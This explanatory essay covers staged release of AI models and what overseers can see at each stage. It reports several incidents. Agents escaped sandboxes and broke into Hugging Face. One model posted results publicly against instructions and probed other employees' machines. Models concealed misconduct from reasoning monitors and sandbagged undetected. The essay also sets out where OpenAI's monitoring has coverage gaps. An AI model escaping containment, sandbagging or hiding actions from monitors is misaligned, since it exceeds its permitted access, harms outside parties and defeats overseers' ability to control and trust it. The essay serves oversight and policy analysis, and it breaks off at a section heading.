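# Staged release and tool-wrapping of AI models, and what oversight loses at each stage

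## Who oversees a model, and what they need to see

Staged release is the practice of widening access to an AI model in steps. The developer's employees use the model first. Selected outside testers may come next, then selected customers, then anyone who will pay to use it online. Other companies build it into products, and some developers eventually publish the model itself for download. Oversight means finding out whether a model is safe enough for its next use, and stopping it if it is not. The evidence available to overseers changes from step to step. For example, the engineer who trained a model can open files that a customer does not know exist, while the customer sees the model do things that nobody tried in the laboratory.

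### The parts of a coding assistant

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing login test. The assistant is built around a model, a trained network that takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Checkpoints saved on Monday and Friday may produce different fixes, even under the same product name.

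Log-probabilities are the model's probabilities for each possible next piece of text, on a logarithmic scale. If the model gave one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, the natural logarithms are about −0.69 and −4.6. The programmer sees only the word that the software picked, while someone with the log-probabilities also sees how close the model came to writing something else.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The full text of this reasoning is called the raw chain of thought. Here, it might include a remark that deleting the test would be quicker than fixing the bug. The interface may hide that text or show a reasoning summary instead.

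A model that only produces text cannot open a file or run a test itself. A program called the harness reads the model's request to do so, carries it out, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the job ends. The record of those requests and results is the action trace. The model, harness, instructions, filters and screen together make up the system. The same model in two different harnesses makes two systems, so a reassuring test result for one may not hold for the other.

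### The parties and their questions

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into three components: an aspect of the model (such as its weights or training data), a style of access (sampling outputs, inspecting, modifying, or fine-tuning, which means training further on new data), and a group that gets access. The groups range from the company's own staff through governments, auditors and researchers to the general public. A coding assistant adds a few more groups.

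The developer trained the model and holds the weights, the training records and the internal test results. An external evaluator, such as a government institute or a non-profit, tests the model with whatever access the developer grants. A government writes the rules and demands documents where the law allows. The cloud host owns the machines the model runs on and can switch them off, but its contracts may keep it from reading the data that passes through them. The application builder, here the company that sells the assistant, writes the harness and can log each request its product sends and each reply it receives. The user sees a chat window and a changed file. The public sees what the others choose to publish, plus news reports when something goes wrong. One company often fills several of these roles.

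What they want to know comes down to five questions.

| Question | For the coding assistant | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Could it find and exploit a security hole? | Hard tests, preferably including some with the safeguards off |
| What does it tend to do? | Does it delete failing tests when nobody asked? | Many ordinary sessions, with the reasoning behind them |
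| Which version is running? | Is this the checkpoint that the evaluator tested? | Something that ties the running service to particular weights |
| What did it do? | How did this file come to change on Tuesday? | The action trace |
| Can anyone stop it? | Who can end a session, close an account or withdraw the model? | A working switch, and a trial of it |

Stopping a model requires control over it, while the other parts of oversight require observation. People often have one without the other. For example, a programmer can end a session but never learn why the assistant deleted a test, while an evaluator may find out why but have no power to hold back the release.

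Whether overseers can recover missing evidence depends on how it went missing. A developer that stores the raw chain of thought but shows customers a summary can still hand over the full text later, by choice or under a court order. If the developer deleted the text after each session, or never recorded it, the text can't be recovered. Running the model again on the same request may yield similar reasoning, but the software usually picks words partly at random, so the rerun is new evidence of how the model tends to behave and not a record of the original session.

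### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Before 2019, AI researchers generally expected one another to publish code and weights along with a paper. OpenAI departed from this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), cites fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as the reasons. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, immediately. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last and largest to 5 November.

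OpenAI planned to watch how people used each size of GPT-2 before publishing the next. Four university groups also got the largest model early, under a licence, to study its risks. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the scores were 6.07 for the May model, 6.72 for the August one and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not know of every threat. People were running GPT-2 on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them, so the lack of reports was only weak evidence that no one was misusing it.

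For his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane studied both this release and the next through 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. Most were AI researchers, and some worked at OpenAI. The sample was not random, because he emailed conference authors in bulk and few answered. He suspects that those who did cared more than most about risk.

Shevlane found that some researchers felt shut out of GPT-2's release. All but the four partner groups had to wait for each public release, and several thought that judging the model's risks was their job. A postdoctoral researcher argued that nobody learns what a model can do, good or bad, until many people try it. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed, but added that once open trials have shown that a model can be misused, "it's too late". Other laboratories also undermined the release schedule. By August 2019,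 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A few companies held back out of courtesy, including AI21 Labs, which thought the fears were overblown but still kept to OpenAI's model sizes. Shevlane concludes that too many people could build the model, because its methods were not new and the computing was affordable.

GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2 and much harder to copy. In June 2020 OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and offered an application programming interface (API) through which approved outsiders could send text to the model and get text back. Access began with a private beta, an early form of the limited releases that developers were still using in 2026. OpenAI gave three reasons for using an API: it would bring in money, few customers could have run so large a model themselves, and the company could change or end access if an application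 turned out to be harmful. Applications had to pass a review before going live. One staff member described the arrangement to Shevlane as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

Through the API, OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-3 and act on what it saw. With GPT-2, it could only look for traces of use in public. Outside researchers used the API to measure GPT-3's truthfulness, mathematical ability and bias against Muslims, and Shevlane thinks far more people studied the model than OpenAI could have managed alone. But they could not inspect the weights or the activations (the values inside the network as it processes a text), compare earlier checkpoints or search the training data. One interviewee complained that without the training data, researchers could not reliably tell a new answer from one the model had copied from the internet. OpenAI also knew which applications customers were building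 but published no breakdown of them.

Much of this was information that the developer withheld and could have chosen to release. Shevlane suggests providing a search tool for the training data, access to tens or hundreds of checkpoints, and statistics on use by type of application. An OpenAI interviewee thought the loss was smaller than it looked, since people who study the insides of networks still had plenty to learn from small open models. That seems fair for general science, but small models are less help to someone who has to judge GPT-3 in particular.

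### Structured access and the six levels

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned the GPT-3 arrangement into a general proposal. Structured access means letting people use or study a model through an interaction that the developer controls. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls keep the user from getting around the use controls by building another model or altering the existing one, for example by retraining it to work without a filter.

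His argument starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. An API lets people use the model without giving them a copy of the weights. Withholding only part of the information works badly, and his example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no text without that code, but if they found a substitute online, they had the whole working model. Publishing the weights is so different from every earlier step because the giver cannot take the information back and the receiver can pass it on.

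Outsiders can still study a model whose weights are private. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane proposed that researchers send in analysis code to be run on the model and get back the results, or that developers give them logins with deeper access than customers have. He considered it an open research question how much a developer can expose in this way before somebody can steal the model.

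*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release practices from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of openness: fully closed, like DeepMind's Gopher; gradual or staged, like GPT-2; hosted on the developer's own site, like Midjourney; open through an API, like GPT-3; downloadable; and fully open, with training data and code included, like BLOOM. More open releases let outsiders audit more but leave the developer with less control. A developer that plans to open a model in stages may not be able to keep to its schedule. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

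One problem with a single scale is that staged release is a schedule while the other five levels are kinds of access, so a model can be at two levels at once. Kembery and colleagues object more generally that a spectrum suggests usefulness grows evenly with openness, whereas access to one component may serve a purpose that access to another does not. A researcher who downloads a model's weights, for example, does not learn from them what was in the training data.

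### What processing can do to a record

Between the model and the overseer there is usually a chain of processing. Someone boils a transcript down to a summary, or a thousand test answers down to a score. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, puts a ceiling on what comes out. Let X be what the overseer wants to know, Y a record that bears on it, and Z anything that someone computes from Y alone. Then

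I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The quantity I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, in bits. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) measures the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X|Y) the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. In words, no processing of a record can add information about the thing it records. The proof takes two lines. Split the information that Y and Z jointly hold about X in two ways:

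I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Someone who has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The loss, I(X;Y) − I(X;Z), therefore equals I(X;Y|Z), which is how much more a person who has only the processed record could learn about X from the full one, and is never negative.

Suppose that when a test fails, the coding assistant does one of four things equally often: it fixes the bug, deletes the test, writes the expected answer straight into the code, or gives up. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the action trace shows which one it did, so I(X;Y) = 2. A manager's dashboard draws on the trace and shows "no failing tests" in the first three cases and "test failing" in the last. It carries 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits, and the other 1.19 are lost. When the dashboard shows "no failing tests", the chance that the assistant fixed the bug is one in three.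 No analysis of the dashboard can improve on that estimate, but the manager could find out from the trace if it was kept.

The theorem is limited as a guide to oversight because it counts the information that is there in principle, which may be more than a reader can find. A one-line label naming which of the four things happened carries the same 2 bits as a trace of several thousand lines, and most people would rather have the label. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, described a related example to Shevlane. His group trained classifiers to detect qualities such as rudeness in a text from the activations at a single layer of a language model. The classifiers did better at deeper layers, up to the second-to-last, but their performance collapsed at the last. Taken over the whole text, each layer works only from the layer before it, so deeper layers cannot have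 held more information about the text and must have held it in a form that was easier to use. At the last layer, the information may have been lost, or it may have been in a form that the classifier could not read. The result as Leahy described it does not settle which.

The inequality also holds only when Z comes from Y alone. A later stage of release can add evidence that no earlier record contained, especially about how people use the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company prepared for political disinformation and then caught hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's outputs to hinder long misleading articles, but in a pilot study the cap made little difference to rule-breaking. Users also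 found abilities that OpenAI had missed. A staff member told Shevlane that OpenAI's researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software code, and that users then got much better code from it by writing better prompts.

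## Training and internal use: what only the developer sees

The developer has the fullest evidence about a model before anyone outside the company has used it. During training, and later while staff try the model on their own work, the developer can read almost everything it writes and look inside the network as it runs. Few people have this access, and nearly all of them work for the company.

### The developer's records

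In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list of what OpenAI will give them access to, depending on need: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the researchers who did the work. A developer can also have activations, raw chains of thought and a log of what its staff did with the model. It may keep a version without refusal training, the part of training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. That version will attempt things the finished model refuses, so testing it gives a better idea of what the model can do.

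The developer can make some of these again later. Others exist only if someone saves them at the time.

| Record | What it can show | If nobody saved it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | When in training a behaviour appeared | Retraining costs a great deal and is unlikely to give exactly the same weights |
| Activations | What the network was computing during a particular reply | Recomputable, if the checkpoint and the full text survive |
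| Raw chains of thought | Why the model acted, so far as its written reasoning is a guide | Lost |
| Version without refusal training | Abilities that refusals hide | The developer can train another from a saved checkpoint |
| Evaluation transcripts | How the model earned its score, and whether it cheated | Lost; a new run gives new transcripts |
| Staff prompts and action traces | Behaviour in real work, with real access | Lost |
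| Network and system logs | What the model's actions did to other machines | Lost |

Overseers should insist on records of the text and the checkpoint, but storing every activation would be wasteful. Running the same text through the same checkpoint reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences. If a network has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every piece of text, the activations take up 2 megabytes per piece. A session of 100,000 pieces would produce 200 gigabytes of activations, while its text would fit in about half a megabyte.

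OpenAI gave similar advice about text in September 2026, when it recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the aim is to make incidents easier to investigate and to stop agents from hiding what they did. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score. They do not cover staff use, where the work is harder to repeat.

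A saved chain of thought can still mislead. OpenAI has seen models keep misbehaving but stop mentioning it in their reasoning after they lost reward for revealing it there. According to NDTV Profit, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers its monitors, so that the model has no incentive to hide misconduct. This may not be enough, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests, as the blogger thezvi relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value soon in the cases that matter, but accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

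### Three stages, and what OpenAI relies on at each

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what it can reach and do. The company is not yet confident of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), so it relies more on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Virtual machines separate the model's work from the underlying computers, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests this containment by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

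In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the same post by a Chinese technology site, says staff can then give it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI relies more on alignment here, along with system-level safeguards and live monitoring. It watches particularly for attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive data to the wrong place. External deployment opens the model to a wider range of people and organisations, and alignment and system-level controls matter even more.

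OpenAI loosens the containment when the model moves from the laboratory to the staff, and outsiders have no way to notice the move. The weights may be the same before and after. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move and says its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. All of these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its foundation.

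OpenAI accepts that a model can be dangerous before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for severe risks since April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. For a model at the "High" level, one step below, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it.

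### How much the monitors cover

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was able to monitor the test for misaligned behaviour but was not doing so, according to *OpenAI*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

OpenAI then widened the monitoring. By mid-August it was required for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as one OpenAI calls Sol, and for every use of the stronger Astra models with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That is a lot of money for a large developer, but small compared with the training delays OpenAI accepted over the same period.

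OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the company's monitoring system as of that date. Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every RL run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. OpenAI also monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and most workloads of the models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. These claims about coverage are the company's own, and it gave no detection rates.

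OpenAI first screens most activity with probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations. Whatever they flag goes to a second AI model, which reviews the conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If this reviewer also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs the case, and the most serious cases go to a person. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes passed. NDTV Profit reports that frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so 5% is not the share of all activity reviewed.

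The sample is good for estimating how often the probes miss something and poor at catching any single case. If the probes miss n unrelated events, and the reviewer recognises every one that it sees, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including any one missed event. There must be 14 missed events for an even chance that the sample includes at least one, and 45 for a 90% chance. Each missed event found in the sample suggests about 20 in total.

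Automatic monitoring covers more activity than staff are promptly alerted to, because false alarms keep OpenAI from paging them about everything at all hours. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can page staff at any hour. Pages about other traffic go out during working hours, and those about internal Codex traffic are switched off. A serious finding in an employee's Codex session may therefore go unnoticed until somebody reads the log.

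To find out whether the wider system would have helped in July, OpenAI ran its current monitors over the recorded behaviour of the agents. In this replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face's systems. Business Today and other press accounts give the same times, but these all come from OpenAI, and nobody independent has published a check. OpenAI's engineers also already knew this case and had expanded the system because of it. The result is therefore decent evidence that this failure would now set off an alarm early, but much weaker evidence about how the system would handle a new kind of incident. The replay was possible because the July records had survived.

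In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

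Its repair is a central service called Control Room, described by Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identity number, and before the model produces output for that job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once someone or something has stopped a job, the model can produce nothing more for it after 35 seconds at most. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request. A job that uses agents must also be tied to an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run, so the service gives OpenAI a register of its research jobs as well as a way to stop them.

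METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. They concluded that around 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. They did not assess the later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. It would be reasonable to treat "all internal Codex traffic" as OpenAI's intended coverage until someone repeats the check.

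### A pause that outsiders heard about afterwards

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, about an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The public already knew that the model existed, because about two months earlier OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The post revealed that staff had been using the model for their work, that it had done things the company's tests had not captured, and that OpenAI had paused access to it, then restored limited access several weeks before the post.

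By then, outsiders could not influence the decision to resume. The post also gives them little to judge it by, because it leaves out the dates of the pause, the number of employees with access and the number of incidents.

One of the incidents happened partly in public. During an internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model got past its sandbox and submitted them to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Participants in the project compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several competitors had already seen and used the method, and a series of record-setting entries cite it. OpenAI does not say whether any of them knew at the time that the submission came from a model that had left its sandbox. The submission was public, but without OpenAI's records it looked like a clever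 competition entry.

The episode also shows that internal use can reveal behaviour that shorter tests miss, in this case during long sessions of real work. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The monitor looks at the whole session, whereas the older controls judged one action at a time.

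Before restoring access, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This was a weaker test than the October replay because the model ran afresh. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way again, partly because of randomness and partly because the environments could not be rebuilt perfectly.

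Readers may also disagree about what counts as "low severity". In one of the missed cases, the model, without good reason, explored other machines under its user's name and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out.

Reactions to the disclosure varied. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own work. The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, agreed that the pause was good news but thought it was a bad sign that a pause should count as good news. He also warned that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI's post is more open to this criticism about patching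 than to a charge of concealment, since the company published those examples voluntarily.

Developers more often disclose information about internal use when they release a model, in the system card, a document that reports their safety tests. The card for GPT-6.2 has a section on internal deployment, which, according to thezvi's summary, describes controls similar to those on outside use. That helps a customer decide whether to adopt the model, but it comes too late for anyone who wanted to judge the internal use before release. If the developer never releases the model, it may never publish a card.

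### What the law reaches

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are both relevant to this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public account of how it meets them. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May and said that its older Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond what the law requires.

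The framework's risk assessments apply to models used outside the company. They cover internal use only in some cases, which the passage does not specify, and only for risks that come from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The severe harms the framework addresses include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nothing in the July post comes near that, although a model that gets around a sandbox does seem to be circumventing oversight.

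Under the framework's chapter on incidents, staff assess, investigate and contain an event, then analyse whether it meets the legal criteria for external reporting. For California, these include the act's category of "critical safety incident". If the event meets the criteria, OpenAI will report it to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". The chapter doesn't name the authorities or specify the deadlines. The act and the Code do, and they are better sources for these details because the framework is one company's reading of its own duties.

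The process has two weaknesses even if OpenAI applies it faithfully. OpenAI makes the first decision about whether its own incident was reportable. The report promised in the chapter goes to authorities, so customers and the public may learn nothing. The July post does not mention telling any regulator about the pause.

The courts may reveal more information. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's allegation, and outsiders can't confirm or refute the number because OpenAI holds the records that would settle it.

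### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers worry evaluators working on their premises could carry trade secrets to rivals. Training data and methods are expensive to produce and easy to copy once known. An action trace from staff use may contain private messages or unreleased code. A full account of how a model escaped also shows how to repeat the escape until the company has fixed the flaw that allowed it. Details of what the monitors skip would help anyone trying to evade them.

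Companies tend to withhold more than these reasons justify. A rival would learn almost nothing from the date of a pause, the number of staff with access or a count of incidents by severity. The security argument is strong at first but weakens as the company repairs the gaps. In its July post, OpenAI described its failures in some detail within weeks of dealing with them. Neither argument is much of a reason to deny a regulator or an external evaluator confidential access to the records.

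Outside reviewers who see confidential material may not be free to tell the public what they found. OpenAI received the full 61-page report from METR and Redwood, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that began work in November, got better terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, so readers of its report will at least know where the gaps are.

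## Giving external evaluators access before release

Outside evaluators can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access, and largely on the developer's terms. If an evaluator who had a month and could inspect the whole network reports finding nothing dangerous, that finding deserves much more trust than the same report from an evaluator who had five days and a chat window. Anyone who negotiates access or relies on the resulting report needs to know what an evaluator can ask for and what remains unknown when the developer refuses.

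*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of what external evaluators can be given when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into a network. The taxonomy draws on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts, and has three categories: access to the model, information about the model, and time. More of each should reduce both false negatives, where the evaluator misses a danger, and false positives, where the evaluator overstates one.

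### Access to the model

With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. These labels are too coarse for a contract. Charnock and colleagues class the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without refusal training, and the option to switch off filters as black-box access, but a filtered chat window with none of these is also black-box access. An evaluator should therefore ask for each item by name.

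| Item to ask for | Class | What the evaluator can't find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Black-box | Whether a wrong answer came from inability, a quiet refusal or deliberate underperformance |
| Version without refusal training | Black-box | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals |
| Filters switched off | Black-box | How much of the protection comes from the filters and how much from the model |
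| Checkpoints from training | Black-box | When in training an ability appeared |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | The exact chance of a particular answer |
| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | Whether a little further training brings out abilities that prompting missed |
| Activations | Grey-box in part, white-box in full | Whether the network's internal state holds something that its text leaves out |

When a model answers a hard virology question wrongly, it may not know the answer, it may have avoided giving it, or it may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model's reasoning often shows which of these happened, but ordinary customers seldom see it in full, so the evaluator has to ask for it. This reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag without its monitors noticing, and that it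 was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show more about what it can do than what it tends to do. An evaluator should still insist on seeing the raw reasoning, but can't assume the model tried its best just because the reasoning shows no sign of sandbagging.

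Refusal training changes the model, while filters belong to the system around it, so an evaluator needs to be able to remove each separately. If a model completes 40 of 100 harmful tasks with neither protection, five with refusals alone, and one with both, an evaluator who sees only the last figure can't tell whether the model is weak or well guarded. The difference matters once somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the protections. It matters even more if somebody steals the weights, because a thief doesn't have to run the developer's filters.

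Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator train the model on data the evaluator supplies, using the developer's machines. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the ability and the prompts had failed to elicit it. A score obtained without fine-tuning is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an upper bound. Charnock and colleagues consider this access especially valuable when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves, since the evaluator would otherwise be testing a less capable model than customers could produce.

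Activations may help evaluators find problems that a model's text doesn't reveal. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite a game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while another with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell how much the weights contributed. Activations could also help evaluators find backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because nobody can try every possible input. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box testing on a closed model as of January 2026. The evidence for its value came from models whose weights were public.

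### What a number of trials can establish

Evaluators often report that nothing went wrong in their trials. If a model fails with probability p on each request, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model shows no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on a commercial service may stop evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically significant result, so a request for access should state how many queries the evaluator may send.

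The calculation also depends on the trials resembling real use, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. If a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being evaluated, even three million clean trials are weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

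Log-probabilities help with a different problem, the noise that comes from sampling. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks ten times gets an estimate with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14,

so anything from one to five dangerous answers in ten would be unsurprising. Getting the standard error down to 0.01 would take 2,100 samples. With log-probabilities, the evaluator reads −1.20 next to that option, computes e^(−1.20) ≈ 0.30, and has the rate from a single query.

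For a whole test the saving is smaller, because the evaluator has sampled the questions too. If a test has m questions drawn from a larger pool, and the evaluator samples k answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/k) / m,

where pᵢ is the model's rate of dangerous answers on question i. Log-probabilities remove only the second term. Say the rate is 0.1 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest. One answer to each of 100 questions gives a standard error of 0.046, and log-probabilities reduce it to 0.020. Without them the evaluator would need 525 questions to do as well.

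This works only when the answer is a single choice. If the model reasons first, the log-probability applies to the answer that follows one line of reasoning, and the evaluator still has to sample several. For long tasks, log-probabilities hardly help. One of AISI's cyber tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and its published averages are based on about ten runs for models such as Claude Mythos Preview. If a model completed the attack in three runs out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be 7% to 65%. The evaluator could narrow that interval only with more runs, each of which can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

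### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide the documents an evaluator might request into four groups: training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures. Within each group, the developer can disclose a little or a lot. Even a short list of the hazardous topics that the training data included or left out helps an evaluator decide where to look. The system prompt, which contains the instructions the developer places ahead of the user's request, is easy to share and useful, because without it an evaluator may conclude that the model can't do a task it was only told to decline.

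The developer's internal results are harder to get. At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer only answers a yes-or-no question about them. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an answer is useful, but it carries at most one bit of information. METR would have needed the methods and transcripts to learn how the company's tests had gone and whether a low score reflected a weak model or a test run with too little effort.

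Evaluators need enough time to use the access they are given. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build a suitable harness or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of that. Apollo worried that the model's low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested, a possibility that takes extra time to investigate.

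Those figures describe practice before 2026, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. At least one later visit was also short. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI's offices. To judge a pre-release evaluation of a 2026 model, readers need to know how many working days it took as well as which tests were run. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers three suites of cyber tests. On the easy tasks in one suite, which uses real software with no planted flaws, success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. That is strong evidence of a capability however quickly Irregular worked, but if it had found little, the first thing to ask would be how long it had looked.

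A developer that limits one kind of access can sometimes compensate by giving more of another. Log-probabilities let an evaluator with little time get precise estimates from fewer queries, and good documentation helps them interpret results faster. But Charnock and colleagues do not think the three kinds of access can replace one another. A complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, and an evaluator with five days will not get through a thousand pages of internal reports.

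### Three levels, and what the EU Code requires

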